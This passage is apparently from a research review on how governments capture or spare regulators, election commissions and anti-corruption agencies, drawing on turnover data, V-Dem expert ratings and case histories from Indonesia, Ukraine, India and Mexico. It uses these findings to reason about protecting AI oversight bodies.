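A government can also avoid conflict by choosing a head who already agrees with it. Ennser-Jedenastik (2015), in *The Politicization of Regulatory Agencies*, looked for party ties among about 700 people appointed to senior posts at more than 100 regulators in 16 West European countries between 1996 and 2013. The study counted former elected office, candidacy, work as a political aide and party membership as ties. Among the fifth of appointees whose agencies had the least legal independence, 14% had ties to a governing party, compared with 35% among the fifth whose agencies had the most.

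Even with controls for the agency's size and age, the type of post, the rule of law and differences between countries, the estimated probability of appointing a government ally rose from 3% at the least protected agencies to between 26% and 28% at the most protected. Ennser-Jedenastik argues that politicians who cannot give an agency orders have more reason to put an ally in charge of it. The odds of a party appointment were also nearly three times as high for the top job as for other senior posts.

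These results are compatible with Hanretty and Koop's and may help explain them. If governments put more allies in charge of well-protected agencies, some of their heads may keep their jobs because ministers are happy with them. But party ties do not prove obedience, and an ally of one government may be a nuisance to the next. Earlier work by Ennser-Jedenastik found that ties to opposition parties put agency heads at greater risk where legal independence is low, while high legal independence protects heads with such ties. A strong statute may therefore do little to restrain the government that makes the first appointment, but more to restrain its successor.

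Politicians can also influence agency heads through the prospect of later jobs. A regulator who hopes for a ministry, an ambassadorship or a seat on a state company's board has a reason to please the government even without any threat of dismissal. Coroado and Magalhães (2023) examine the backgrounds and later careers of board members at Portuguese regulators, and evidence of this kind could reveal such rewards. Turnover data would not show them, because an official who leaves for a job given as a reward and one who is quietly pushed out each count as one departure.

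### Changing laws and weaker democracies

A statute's score describes the law on one date, but governments can change the law later. Rangoni and Thatcher (2022), in *National de-delegation in multi-level settings*, describe how European politicians gave independent regulators significant powers over markets such as communications and energy, and then politicised them. Hanretty and Koop compared statutes from around the early 2000s with departures of agency heads over each agency's whole life. They found similar results when they included only departures from 1990 to 2010. But to find out what happens when legal protection weakens, researchers would have to rescore each statute after every amendment and check whether agency heads then left sooner.

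The studies by Hanretty and Koop, Maggetti and Ennser-Jedenastik all cover stable West European democracies, which is a bigger problem for applying their findings to governments that dislike scrutiny. They exclude Hungary, Poland and Turkey, where governments have brought regulators under closer political control. Hanretty and Koop expect the rule of law to matter in newer democracies too. They cite research by Jordana and Ramió, who used measures related to turnover and found regulators in Latin America less independent on average than those in Western Europe. But a strong statute could have less effect in a country with weak courts than the West European average, and these studies cannot show how much less.

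The measures may also fail where one party entrenches itself. Suppose a party wins an election, immediately installs a loyal head at the regulator, and wins three more elections over the next 16 years with the same head in place. Turnover is 1 ÷ 16 = 0.06, much better than the West European average, and vulnerability is 1 ÷ 4 = 0.25, worse than average. The agency scores 0.96 on Hanretty and Koop's combined scale, almost exactly the West European average, although the ruling party has controlled it throughout.

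Departures are therefore most informative where parties take turns in office and an agency has had several heads. The US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, for example, is too new for either rate to mean much. For young agencies and for countries with an entrenched ruling party, researchers need evidence from while a head is still in office, such as country experts' ratings of election commissions' autonomy.

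## Expert-coded data on election commissions

Country experts may know that a commission obeys the government even when officials' departure dates do not show it, so political scientists have asked thousands of these experts to rate election commissions and elections. The ratings suggest that commissions free of government direction run better elections, and that a commission's legal form is a poor guide to whether it is free. They also suggest that courts, journalists and civic groups can partly make up for a commission that lacks this freedom. But the ratings are opinions, and experts may base their rating of a commission on how well its election went.

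### How ratings become scores

The largest source is Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project at the University of Gothenburg. It asks experts how much autonomy from the government a country's election commission has in applying election law. The five possible answers run from 0 (controlled by the government) to 4 (fully autonomous). Typically, five experts from a pool of more than 4,000 answer for each country and year. About 85% of the pool are academics, and about two-thirds are citizens or residents of the country they rate, according to V-Dem's *Methodology*.

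A simple average of the five answers would be misleading, because some experts are stricter than others. V-Dem instead infers a commission's true autonomy from the answers, much as Hanretty and Koop inferred legal independence from statutes. In simplified form:

perceived autonomy = z + e

Each expert perceives a commission's true level, z, with some error, e, and uses personal cut-off points to turn that perception into one of the five answers. Suppose z is 0.6 and neither of two experts makes an error. Expert A gives a 3 to any commission above 0.4, while expert B requires 0.9. A answers 3 and B answers 2, although both perceive the same level.

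To find out which experts score strictly, V-Dem has some experts rate several countries and some rate the same hypothetical cases. If one expert regularly gives lower scores than others for identical cases, V-Dem's statistical model raises its estimate of that expert's cut-offs between scores and treats, for example, their 2 as roughly equal to another expert's 3. The model also estimates how reliable each expert is and gives less weight to the erratic ones.

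The result is a best estimate with a range that covers 68% of the probability. V-Dem converts both back to the 0-to-4 scale to make them easier to read, and treats a change as real only if the ranges before and after do not overlap. If a commission falls from 2.6 (range 2.3 to 2.9) to 2.1 (range 1.8 to 2.4), the ranges overlap and the fall may be noise. Even so, Latinoamérica21's *Voting is no longer enough* reports that election commissions in 25 countries have become less independent of the executive by a statistically significant amount.

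The Perceptions of Electoral Integrity survey, which began in 2012, collects expert ratings of individual elections. *Academic Research on EMB Independence* (James, Garnett and Campion, 2024) lists its questions on the election authorities. (Academics call an election commission an electoral management body, or EMB.) Experts rate on a five-point scale whether the authorities were impartial, informed citizens, allowed public scrutiny and performed well. None of these questions covers whether the government interfered with the commission. A commission could score well because nobody put pressure on it, or because it resisted pressure. V-Dem is therefore the better source on independence, and its records go back much further. The Perceptions survey is more useful as a separate measure of how well an election went.

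### Legal form and actual independence

*The Rise of Electoral Management Bodies* (Langford, Schiel and Wilson, 2022) reports a correlation of just 0.08 between election bodies' legal classification as independent, governmental or mixed and V-Dem's ratings of their autonomy. The number of constitutions that provide for independent electoral oversight rose from 11 in 1950 to 75 in 2013, without a matching rise in average autonomy. In the paper's data on 153 states from 1950 to 2019, constitutional provision for independent oversight also had no clear association with public concern about whether elections were free and fair.

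Part of the explanation is that countries often create an independent commission because their elections have gone badly. Many old democracies, such as Sweden and Germany, never created one and still run clean elections from within government. Comparing the two groups therefore makes independent commissions look harmful. Birch and Van Ham (2017), in *Getting away with foul play*, found this pattern in 1,047 national elections held under 156 electoral regimes between 1990 and 2012. When they left out the established democracies, the association between legal independence and election quality turned positive but was not statistically significant.

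Actual independence was much more clearly associated with election quality. Birch and Van Ham measured quality by averaging expert ratings of vote buying, government intimidation, violence and other irregularities such as ballot stuffing, on a scale from 0 to 4. Moving from the lowest value of commission autonomy to the highest was associated with a 1.3-point increase in election quality, about a third of the scale. A more realistic improvement of one point in autonomy would be associated with an increase of about 0.3 points. The estimate compares elections in the same country at different times, so lasting national differences such as geography or colonial history cannot explain the association. The commission's staff and resources also mattered, separately from its autonomy.

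Carolien van Ham and Holly Ann Garnett found a similar result in a survey that 78 election bodies in 72 countries answered about their own organisation between July 2016 and October 2017. In their 2024 presentation, James and colleagues say that legal independence affected actual independence in this research. In *Who runs elections and how can they be improved*, a 2019 summary that van Ham and Garnett co-wrote, James, Loeber and colleagues describe the link between institutional design and actual independence as weak, and the link between actual independence and election quality as significant. They conclude that legal reform should be only one of several ways to make a commission more independent. This is close to what Hanretty and Koop found for West European regulators.

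In *Do Formal rules matter*, Nascimento (2026) tried to trace how law affects commissions' autonomy and how autonomy affects election quality. The study combined V-Dem's ratings, the integrity survey's 0-to-100 scores and data on commissions' legal design for 157 national elections worldwide. Commissions formally supervised by political parties scored 0.40 points lower on V-Dem's autonomy scale, while those whose heads had legally secure tenure scored 0.20 points higher. Surprisingly, commissions under formal government control scored 0.50 points higher, which may again reflect well-run ministries in established democracies.

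The second half of the chain is less convincing. Nascimento reports in the text that autonomy has a large positive effect on election quality, 6.04 points, but that number does not appear in the published table. The table's row labels also seem to have slipped by a line. If so, the coefficient for autonomy is −2.3 with a standard error of 1.9, which is no detectable effect. The study explains 84% of the variation in autonomy, partly because one of its explanatory variables already includes autonomy. That variable is V-Dem's index of electoral democracy, which has clean elections as a component, and V-Dem's *Structure of Aggregation* lists the commission's autonomy among the ingredients of clean elections. The study's most useful result is probably the one on party supervision, though Birch and Van Ham regard the evidence on a related practice, letting parties choose commissioners, as unsettled.

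### Where legal design may matter most

Van Ham and Staffan Lindberg suggested in 2015 that these results might be mixed because legal design has an effect only in some countries. They expected it to matter most where both democracy and the quality of the state are middling. In a dictatorship, the ruler can ignore the commission's statute. In an established democracy with professional officials and strong courts, even a ministry will count the votes honestly. In countries between these extremes, a government may want to cheat but still face consequences for openly breaking the law, so a protective statute could change the government's behavior.

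The argument is persuasive, but the evidence for it is thin. The 2024 presentation lists van Ham and Lindberg's study among those in which a commission's legal type had mixed effects on election quality. Birch and Van Ham's result improved when they dropped established democracies, which fits the theory but could easily be chance. Langford and colleagues cite research by Hartlyn and colleagues that fits it better. In Latin America, where most democracies are young, elections since 1980 tended to be freer and fairer when commissions were independent and professional.

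Langford and colleagues found a related pattern for actual independence. In democracies, the estimated rate of widespread electoral violence was about 55% where commissions had no autonomy and about 44% where they had the world's average level. In non-democracies, it was about 22% regardless of autonomy. A commission's independence may matter little where an election cannot remove the government. But the study found no similar difference for constitutional protection, the kind of legal design the theory is about.

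### Institutions that can stand in for a commission

Elections can be free and fair even when the commission is weak. The commission showed clear partiality in 24% of the elections that Birch and Van Ham studied, yet experts rated 19% of those elections free and fair. Birch and Van Ham argue that other institutions can do part of the commission's work. A court can overrule an unlawful decision, a newspaper can expose fraud, and civic groups can watch the polling stations.

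To test this, they estimated how much independent courts, free media and free civil society improved elections at each level of the commission's autonomy. All three helped most where the commission was least autonomous. The effects of courts and civil society became undetectable at about 2 on the 0-to-4 scale, where a commission's autonomy is ambiguous. The media's effect remained detectable until about 3, where commissions are almost fully autonomous.

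Partly independent courts and partly free civil society brought no significant improvement, but partly free media did. The result for civil society was the least secure, because it disappeared when Birch and Van Ham replaced their measure, from a human rights dataset, with V-Dem's.

In The Gambia under Yahya Jammeh, a court checked an election commission that had little autonomy. The commission's autonomy rarely scored above 1.5 after 1996, and the government harassed the press. In September 2005, the commission decided to let people with voter cards vote in four by-elections even if their names were missing from the main register. Opposition parties sued, and the High Court struck down the decision the day before the vote because it could enable fraud. The country's elections scored fairly well between 2002 and 2011.

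In Madagascar, the media filled this role. The election commission scored below 1.3 for autonomy from 1990 to 2009, yet all seven elections Birch and Van Ham list for the period scored above 2 for quality. Private radio stations had given the opposition a voice since 1991, and independent media helped push President Didier Ratsiraka to accept defeat in 2002. In Guinea-Bissau, where the law did not provide for domestic election observers, a coalition of about 40 civic groups informally observed the 2005 vote.

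These cases also show that a decent score for election quality may guarantee little. Jammeh won every presidential election in that period comfortably and kept dismissing election commissioners. Madagascar had what was effectively a coup in 2009, and Guinea-Bissau had coups in 2003 and 2012. Birch and Van Ham's scale measures intimidation, violence and fraud, but not whether the commission would have announced an opposition victory, which is the hardest test of its independence.

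Malawi's constitutional court annulled the 2019 election because the electoral commission had announced the results without first dealing with complaints. Despite political pressure and threats, the judges ordered a new election within 150 days, and the opposition won it. Langford and colleagues suggest that courts may also protect commissions before anything goes wrong. In their data, judicial independence had a correlation of 0.78 with a commission's autonomy, almost ten times the correlation for the commission's legal classification.

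That correlation is discouraging for the substitution argument, though. If commissions tend to be weak where courts are weak, then countries with captured commissions, which most need a strong court, will often lack one. The Gambia's combination of a fairly independent judiciary and an obedient commission is probably unusual.

### Reverse causation and guesswork by experts

An association between autonomy and clean elections does not prove that autonomy causes them. A popular government that expects to win honestly has no reason to stuff ballot boxes or pressure the commission. Clean elections can also bring in governments that respect the commission. Langford and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suspect that causation runs both ways, with democracy strengthening courts, courts strengthening commissions, and commissions strengthening democracy. Birch and Van Ham's comparisons within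 countries rule out permanent national differences as an explanation, but not a change of government that improves both autonomy and elections.

The experts may add a second kind of error. Most cannot observe phone calls between a minister and a commissioner, so they may infer the commission's independence from how the election went. If gangs attack polling stations, an expert may assume that the government controlled the commission, although the commission may have done its best. V-Dem uses a single survey for elections and political parties, so the same person can rate both the commission's autonomy and the extent of fraud. Inferring one from the other would create a correlation between the two ratings even if the commission's actual independence had no effect on fraud. Correcting for strict and lenient experts does not help if all five make the same inference.

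Nobody can check how often this happens, because V-Dem's experts do not record the facts behind their scores. Maerz, a political scientist at the University of Melbourne, has proposed using AI models to compile background information, with references, for experts to verify, and has outlined a pilot using V-Dem's latest data. This would help document public events such as dismissals and new laws, but would be less useful for private pressure.

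There are two reasons not to dismiss the ratings. First, experts often rate a commission and its election differently, as in Madagascar, so they are not giving one score twice. Second, the survey in which commissions described their own organisation also linked independence to better elections. Garnett and James argue that election officials have practical knowledge that outside experts lack. Officials have reasons to deny interference, but their errors should differ from those of outsiders, so agreement between the two groups is stronger evidence than either group's answers alone. The true effect of autonomy is therefore probably positive but smaller than Birch and Van Ham's 1.3 points.

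### Recent changes in India and Mexico

In India the dispute was about who chooses the election commissioners. Governments had always chosen them, because the constitution left the method to a law that Parliament had never passed. In March 2023 the Supreme Court ruled that, until Parliament acted, the prime minister, the leader of the opposition and the chief justice should together advise on appointments. That December Parliament passed a law that replaced the chief justice with a cabinet minister picked by the prime minister, which gives the government two of the three votes. In March 2024 the court declined to suspend the law. In February 2025 the new committee promoted Gyanesh Kumar to chief election commissioner over the objection of the opposition leader, Rahul Gandhi.

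The appointment rule has not given the government full control of the commission. In June 2024 the commission announced results in which the ruling party lost its parliamentary majority, although the party stayed in power with allies. The Supreme Court also still supervises the commission. In August 2025, after about 6.5 million names were missing from the draft voter roll in the state of Bihar, the court ordered the commission to publish the names and the reasons for their omission. This is the kind of correction that Birch and Van Ham describe, and it did not depend on who had appointed the commissioners.

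In 2022 Mexico's president, Andrés Manuel López Obrador, proposed a constitutional amendment to replace the National Electoral Institute with a smaller body whose councillors would be elected by popular vote. The amendment failed that December because it didn't win a two-thirds majority. The president's party then passed ordinary laws, known as Plan B, that would have eliminated much of the institute's professional staff. Large crowds protested, and in May and June 2023 the Supreme Court struck the laws down because Congress had broken its own procedures in passing them.

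After the 2024 elections, the governing coalition could get the votes to amend the constitution. It replaced the Supreme Court with one elected by voters, which took office in September 2025, and abolished the country's data protection institute. In August 2025, President Claudia Sheinbaum set up a commission to draft another electoral reform. The electoral institute had survived Plan B because the governing party did not control the court and lacked the votes to change the constitution, but it lost both protections within two and a half years.

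### Two findings for an AI oversight body

If van Ham and Lindberg are right, the details of an AI oversight body's statute will matter most in countries where the government sometimes ignores legal limits but faces consequences when it does. Fixed terms and protected budgets would be worth a hard political fight in those countries. They would add less where courts and officials already restrain ministers, and almost nothing where nobody restrains them. The evidence is suggestive at best, so it justifies concentrating effort on the first group of countries but not neglecting the law elsewhere.

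Countries also move along this range, sometimes faster than they can redesign an agency. On V-Dem's 0-to-1 index of liberal democracy, which gives weight to limits on executive power, the United States fell from 0.75 in 2024 to 0.57 in 2025, the largest drop of any country that year. The indicators that fell most included oversight of the executive by non-legislative bodies and investigations by the legislature. An AI oversight body whose political environment protected it when it was founded may need much stronger legal protection a few years later.

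The substitution finding is better supported, and it suggests that an AI body's designers should also consider who could do its work if the government captured it. In an election, substitutes can often find out what happened, as Venezuela's opposition did in 2024 by collecting the printed results forms. A confidential test of an AI model leaves outsiders with no comparable record. Courts, journalists or researchers would need records or access that the government could not easily withdraw, such as a copy of each test report lodged with a court or a parliamentary committee on the day the work is finished. Mexico's experience is a reason to lodge copies in more than one place, because a government strong enough to capture the AI body may later capture the court too.

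## Case histories of anti-corruption agencies under attack

Two attacks on anti-corruption agencies can be followed almost day by day, which shows how governments try to take away an agency's independence and who tries to stop them. Ratings and departure dates can suggest only that independence has been lost. In September 2019 Indonesia's parliament ended the autonomy of one of the world's most successful agencies, and the change lasted. In July 2025 Ukraine's parliament tried to bring two agencies under political control and gave up nine days later. People protested in both countries, but Ukraine's government depended on foreign money, while in Indonesia many of the agency's usual defenders also supported the president.

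### Indonesia's two-week amendment

Indonesia created its Corruption Eradication Commission, the KPK, under a 2002 law. The KPK could tap phones and bring its own prosecutions, and it was separate from the police and the public prosecutors, many of whom were thought to be corrupt. By 2019 it had lost only one of more than 500 prosecutions, according to the University of Melbourne's Indonesia at Melbourne. It had also made enemies in parliament, where its cases had targeted about two dozen members of the 2014–2019 legislature.

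The House of Representatives agreed on 3 September 2019 to amend the KPK's law (Natalia and Haryati, *President Jokowi accentuates KPK's cardinal role in corruption eradication*). President Joko Widodo (Jokowi) had 60 days to respond. He agreed on 11 September, 19 days before the legislators' terms ended (Kompas, *Do not undermine the KPK*, 2019). Two days later he told a press conference that the government rejected several proposed changes, but some of these were not in the draft. By then the House had chosen a police general, Firli Bahuri, as the KPK's next chair, despite an allegation that he had seriously breached ethics rules in an earlier job there.

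The House debated the amendment behind closed doors, without hearing from the KPK, and passed it on 17 September. Only 107 legislators were in the chamber, fewer than the 281 needed for a quorum. A deputy speaker said that 289 had voted, some of them through messaging apps.

Jokowi could still have reversed the law with an emergency regulation, as his predecessor had done with an election law in 2014. He raised this option in late September but had backed away from it by early November, according to The Jakarta Post's *Jokowi lacks political will to save KPK* (2019). The law took effect without his signature 30 days after it passed. In February 2026, Jokowi said he favoured revising it again and described the 2019 amendment as parliament's initiative. *Political parties refute Jokowi's claim about 2019 KPK Law revisions* (Dirgantara and Prabowo, 2026) reports that political parties disputed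 that account.

### What Law 19/2019 changed

The law still called the KPK independent, but it changed almost everything that had made it so.

| | Before | Under Law 19/2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Place in the state | Assigned to no branch of government | Part of the executive |
| Staff | Hired by the KPK on its own terms | Civil servants |
| Wiretaps, searches and seizures | The KPK decides | A new supervisory board must give written permission |
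| Dropping a case against a named suspect | Forbidden | Allowed if the case is unfinished after two years |
| Ethics code | Written by the KPK | Written and enforced by the board |
| Regional offices | Allowed | No longer allowed |

The president chose the first members of the supervisory board without a selection process. Parliament's first draft would have gone further by giving the House the final say over the board and requiring every investigator to come from the police.

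The Constitutional Court later softened the law by ruling that the KPK need only notify the board of a search or wiretap. But the court had helped make the law possible in 2017, when it placed the KPK within the executive. It also left most of the 2019 law in force, and MKRI's *KPK Law Clearly Defines Limits of KPK's Authority* (2026) describes a March 2026 ruling that upheld the law's definition of the KPK's powers.

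The seemingly technical change in employment status led to a purge. Transparency International's *Dismissals, controversial civics test further weaken Indonesia anti-corruption agency KPK* explains that KPK staff had to take an examination on civic values to become civil servants. Dozens, including investigators, failed and lost their jobs in 2021.

### The KPK before and after

Transparency International Indonesia, the national branch of an anti-corruption campaign group, had assessed the KPK a few months before the law passed. In *Assessment of the Indonesia Anti-Corruption Agency 2019*, Suyatmiko and Nicola (2019) rated the agency high, moderate or low on 50 indicators after studying documents and interviewing officials and outsiders. Nicola and Rohman (2023) repeated the assessment four years later. Each high rating earns two points, each moderate rating earns one point, and low ratings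 earn none. The scores are percentages of the maximum possible points.

| Dimension | 2019 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Independence and status | 83 | 28 |
| Staff and budget | 67 | 56 |
| Accountability and integrity | 78 | 61 |
| Detection, investigation and prosecution | 83 | 61 |
| Prevention and education | 88 | 81 |
| Cooperation and external relations | 83 | 58 |
| Overall | 80 | 57 |

The nine indicators of independence carry a maximum of 18 points. In 2019 the KPK scored 15 points (83%), with six high ratings and three moderate ones. In 2023 it scored 5 points (28%). A single rating can fall by at most two points, so at least five of the nine must have dropped, and the result does not depend on one or two harsh judgements.

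The raters were not neutral, though. Transparency International had urged legislators to reject the law, and Nicola worked on both assessments. The scores also don't separate the law's effect from the effect of the people who ran the KPK under it. Firli had many ethics scandals as chair, and in late 2023 the police named him as a corruption suspect.

Case numbers also fell. Indonesia Corruption Watch, a campaign group, counted 62 KPK cases in 2019, 15 in 2020 and 32 in 2021. The pandemic probably explains part of the drop. The KPK still pursued two serving ministers in 2020, one over lobster exports and the other over food aid. Indonesia's score on the Corruption Perceptions Index, where 100 means very clean, fell from 40 in 2019 (The Jakarta Post, *KPK Law may hinder Indonesia's performance in Corruption Perception Index*, 2020) to 34 in 2025 (Putri, *TII offers 3 solutions to reverse Indonesia's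 CPI decline*, 2026), but so much else affects the index that it is weak evidence about one agency.

The KPK lost much of its public support only after it had lost its autonomy. In surveys by the newspaper Kompas, 77.3% of people had a good opinion of the KPK in March 2019, and 76.5% did in October, just after the law passed. By December 2023 the figure was 47.5%. A popular agency that loses its powers may therefore lose its popularity, which makes it harder to restore those powers.

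### Ukraine's nine-day law

In Ukraine, the National Anti-Corruption Bureau (NABU) investigates corruption, and the Specialised Anti-Corruption Prosecutor's Office (SAPO) supervises its cases and takes them to court. On 22 July 2025, parliament passed and President Volodymyr Zelensky signed a law that put both agencies under the prosecutor general, who could now take cases away from NABU. Critics said the president's office had pushed the law through to shield allies from investigation, according to International IDEA's *Parliament backtracks on corruption law but concerns remain* (2025). The Security Service of Ukraine (SBU) presented the crackdown as a defence against Russian influence inside NABU.

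Protests began in the largest cities that day, the first anti-government demonstrations of this size since Russia's full-scale invasion. Foreign lenders also reacted, according to *Ukraine*, an analysis by the Polish research institute OSW. The EU warned that Ukraine could lose payments under a loan scheme that uses the interest on frozen Russian assets, and the International Monetary Fund warned that it could withhold $4.8 billion. Money from two European development banks was also at risk. A German newspaper reported that the EU had threatened to suspend all its financial aid.

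On 31 July parliament voted 331 to 0 for a new law, which Zelensky had proposed and staff of the two agencies had helped draft. The prosecutor general may now take a case from NABU only if wartime conditions or similar circumstances prevent NABU from working, which OSW considers very unlikely. Some of the July changes survived, including one that lets prosecutors outside anti-corruption work get their posts without an open competition. NABU officers must now take lie-detector tests, which OSW sees as a way to justify the claims about Russian infiltration.

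### Pressure on the Ukrainian agencies since 2025

In the year after regaining their powers, the two agencies published investigations that implicated top officials and associates of the president. The court that tries their cases delivered 109 verdicts in 2025, up from 77 in 2024, and another 65 in the first half of 2026, according to ZMINA's *Ukrainian anti-corruption agencies face searches, surveillance and political pressure* (2026). But cases are also taking longer, with the average rising from 405 days in 2025 to 689 days in the first half of 2026.

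Their opponents turned to methods that need no vote in parliament. ZMINA's article summarises a report that Ukrainian civic groups wrote for the European Commission on the year to August 2026. Law enforcement officers searched and detained NABU detectives, and somebody hid listening devices to spy on the heads of NABU units. The civic groups also describe a parliamentary commission of inquiry as a means of pressure, and they list NABU staff who were suspended or charged (Katola, 2026, *Days before the EU grades Ukraine, watchdogs flag trouble with a condition*).

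In autumn 2026 the agencies charged senior law enforcement officials in Operation Carthage, an investigation into an alleged criminal network that ran scam call centres and had influence inside law enforcement. *Ukraine's unfinished fight to reform its law enforcement agencies* (Sukhov, 2026) describes how the case renewed calls to overhaul the police, the prosecutors and the SBU. One of the accused, a former senior SBU officer, denies wrongdoing and has publicly attacked the heads of both agencies. Other officials under investigation claim that the cases are meant to force Ukraine into a bad peace deal with Russia. NABU's director called this part of a "coordinated media attack", according to *Ukraine's anti-graft agencies say they face smear campaign* (Denisova, 2026).

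Ukraine's anti-corruption agencies, NABU and SAPO, name the SBU, the country's security service, as one of the main sources of pressure on their staff. *Zelensky says he holds no power over agencies pressuring Ukraine's anti-corruption institutions* (Denisova, 2026) quotes the head of SAPO as saying that the president's office could stop the media campaign against the agencies "in two minutes". Zelensky told the BBC that he was trying to support the agencies, "but not to the extent of breaking the law, as they are independent institutions". A president should stay out of NABU's cases, but restraining a security service that harasses NABU would not interfere with them, so the agencies' independence is a poor reason not to do it.

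### Why only one attack succeeded

Protest alone does not explain the difference, because Indonesians protested too. Ukraine's government was fighting a war with borrowed money when its lenders warned it, while no lender is known to have made a similar threat to Indonesia. Martial law had also suspended elections in Ukraine, so protesters could not threaten to vote the government out soon, which makes the lenders' warnings look more important. But the two kinds of pressure probably strengthened each other. OSW thinks the protests emboldened Ukraine's Western partners, who had mostly avoided criticising Zelensky during the war.

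The KPK's earlier history is a useful third case because the agency survived attacks without any known threat to outside funding. *From Underdogs to Watchdogs* (Kuris, 2014) describes how police arrested two KPK commissioners, Chandra Hamzah and Bibit Rianto, on extortion charges. The KPK's ethics code required commissioners to log all their social meetings, and the logs showed that the charges were groundless. Citizens held mass protests, foreign diplomats lobbied in private, and the courts sided with the KPK. The president eventually supported it too, police officials admitted fabricating evidence, and parliament dropped an attempt to cut the agency's powers.

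In 2019 that coalition was divided. Many activists supported Jokowi, who had won a second term a few months earlier, and some of them repeated a claim that Islamists had infiltrated the KPK. A second article in Indonesia at Melbourne argues that this split, together with Jokowi's misleading press conference, left the KPK without a united defence. The article is openly hostile to Jokowi, but its account is consistent with the contrast between 2019 and the earlier attack.

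The form of the attack may also have mattered. Ukraine's law gave a political appointee control of two agencies, which was easy to recognise as a takeover. Indonesia's government could present a supervisory board, civil service rules and better coordination with the police as ordinary administrative reform. If citizens need a clear breach to rally around, as Weingast's theory holds, the Indonesian law was harder to organise against.

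The legislators and presidents in the two countries also had different incentives. Many Indonesian legislators had only days left in office and reason to fear prosecution, and Jokowi could not run for a third term. Zelensky's office was reportedly behind both votes in Ukraine, so it could undo the damage as quickly as it had caused it.

Two cases cannot show which of these differences decided the outcome, because they all favor the same result, but the cases are more useful for ruling out simple claims. The KPK was popular and had an excellent record when it lost its autonomy, so popularity and good work are not enough to protect an agency. The earlier attack on the KPK failed without any known threat to funding, so foreign financial pressure is not always needed to stop an attack.

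### Conditionality as a defence

Conditionality means that outsiders grant money or membership only while a government meets a stated condition, such as leaving an agency independent. Ukraine is the clearest success. *Differential public support and the independence of anti-corruption agencies* (Xu and Xu, 2023) reports another in Lithuania, where a US grant on such terms helped to stop parliament from tampering with the country's anti-corruption agency. Hungary is a less encouraging example. It created an Integrity Authority to get the EU to release funds suspended over corruption, and a government that creates an agency for the money has little reason to want it to work.

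Lenders can enforce a loan condition most easily when the breach is public and the government is plainly responsible. A lender can read a statute and demand its repeal within days. It is harder to make a loan conditional on the behaviour of a security service that the president denies controlling, which may be why the pressure on NABU came through the security service after July 2025.

Donors also have other goals and may settle for less than they first demanded. In November 2026 a civil society source told the Kyiv Independent that European Commission officials had yielded to Ukrainian pressure and agreed that international experts should not have a decisive role in selecting Supreme Court judges. *EU calls for robust integrity safeguards amid concerns over reform backsliding* (Sukhov, 2026) reported the claim, which rests on that one unnamed source. If it is right, negotiation can weaken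 a condition without anyone openly abandoning it.

Conditionality works only on governments that need what outsiders offer. The United States and China, where most of the leading AI developers are based, do not depend on foreign loans. Even a government that wants foreign capital may treat strict enforcement as an obstacle to attracting it. Lai (2026) reported in *Government weighs changing corruption law to boost investment climate* that in October 2026 Indonesia's government was considering changes to its general anti-corruption law to improve the investment climate. The changes would clarify what counts as a financial loss to the state. Clearer offences need not mean weaker enforcement, but the goal of attracting investment can be used to argue for or against strict enforcement.

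### Agencies that lasted at least a decade

Kuris studied eight agencies in newer democracies that had each operated for ten years or more. All had faced retaliation, from whisper campaigns to attempts to cut their powers. Kuris calls their dilemma a "spoiler trap". An agency that pursues powerful people invites an attack that may destroy it, while one that avoids them looks timid or biased and loses the public support it needs.

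The agencies dealt with attacks in two ways. The Croatian, Indonesian, Latvian and Slovenian agencies fought their opponents publicly and won. After Latvia's parliament tried to interfere with investigations of political corruption, the president dissolved it, and the next election brought reformers to power. The agencies in Botswana, Ghana, Lithuania and Mauritius kept a lower profile and built up their capacity without provoking a major confrontation.

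Kuris also stresses internal discipline, because opponents can use a scandal against an agency. The KPK spent nearly a year recruiting and training before it announced its first case. Latvia's agency started faster, without formal hiring procedures, and its credibility collapsed when two employees stole about $300,000 in seized assets. The practical value of the KPK's meeting logs became clear when police arrested another of its commissioners for murder. He had no proper record of his outside meetings, and far fewer people defended him.

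The study is weak because it covers only agencies that survived. Agencies that governments destroyed may also have sought allies and kept careful records, and without them for comparison, it is impossible to tell how much these strategies improve an agency's chances of survival. The KPK, one of Kuris's strongest examples, lost its autonomy five years later.

A strong mandate did not save the KPK either. *Comparing anti-corruption agencies* (Gemperle, 2018) presents an index of agencies' capacity in 53 states between 2006 and 2011, combining their mandates, political independence, resources and powers, and accountability. The KPK ranked first in the world, according to *The relationship between anti-corruption agencies, robust enforcement and economic development* (Jenkins, Maslen and Bak, 2021). Gemperle did not set out to predict survival, and one case proves little, but it is a reason not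 to treat a high score for powers and independence as a forecast that an agency will survive.

### When public support protects an agency

Xu and Xu argue that popularity sometimes fails to protect an agency because its protection depends on how much more the public supports the agency than the government. An unpopular government needs a trusted agency to reassure people that somebody is checking it. A popular government can weaken the agency and ask voters to trust the government instead.

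Xu and Xu studied Hong Kong's Independent Commission Against Corruption, founded in 1974 under British rule. They compared its enforcement record from 1974 to 2019 with public opinion, and used surveys from 1992 onwards to study individual attitudes. The commission was most active when people thought other parts of government lacked integrity. People who held that view were also more willing to let it act freely, even if they worried that it might abuse its powers. They conclude that the commission's independence in practice largely survived the return to Chinese rule in 1997.

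Indonesia in 2019 fits this explanation well. The KPK was popular, but so was the newly re-elected president, and many of his supporters believed his claim that he was protecting the agency. An agency may therefore be in more danger under a popular government than under a discredited one.

The evidence from Hong Kong is indirect, however, because it concerns enforcement and attitudes rather than failed attacks on the commission. The data also stop the year before Beijing imposed a national security law on the city. The commission cannot prosecute anyone itself; Hong Kong's justice secretary, who answers to the chief executive, decides which cases go to court. A government that can stop a case at that stage has less need to control the investigators.

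### Whether weaker powers make an agency safer

In later work Kuris distinguished "guard dog" agencies, which can search, arrest and sometimes prosecute, from "watchdog" agencies, which mostly gather information and report. Watchdogs cost less and don't directly threaten anyone with prison, so powerful people have less reason to destroy them. They can also speak more freely, because the rules that protect criminal trials do not bind them. Slovenia's commission had about 30 staff and could not arrest anyone, but its reports on the prime minister and the opposition leader helped start protests that brought down the government.

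Most proposed AI testing bodies would be watchdogs in this sense, so the argument is encouraging for them. But Kuris bases it on examples, and the Slovenian one can also be read as showing future governments that a report can topple them, which makes it as threatening as an arrest. Watchdogs also depend on others to act on their findings. Jenkins and colleagues cite a study of 42 agencies in Asia and the Pacific, in which those with strong powers to investigate and enforce tended to be much more effective at reducing corruption.

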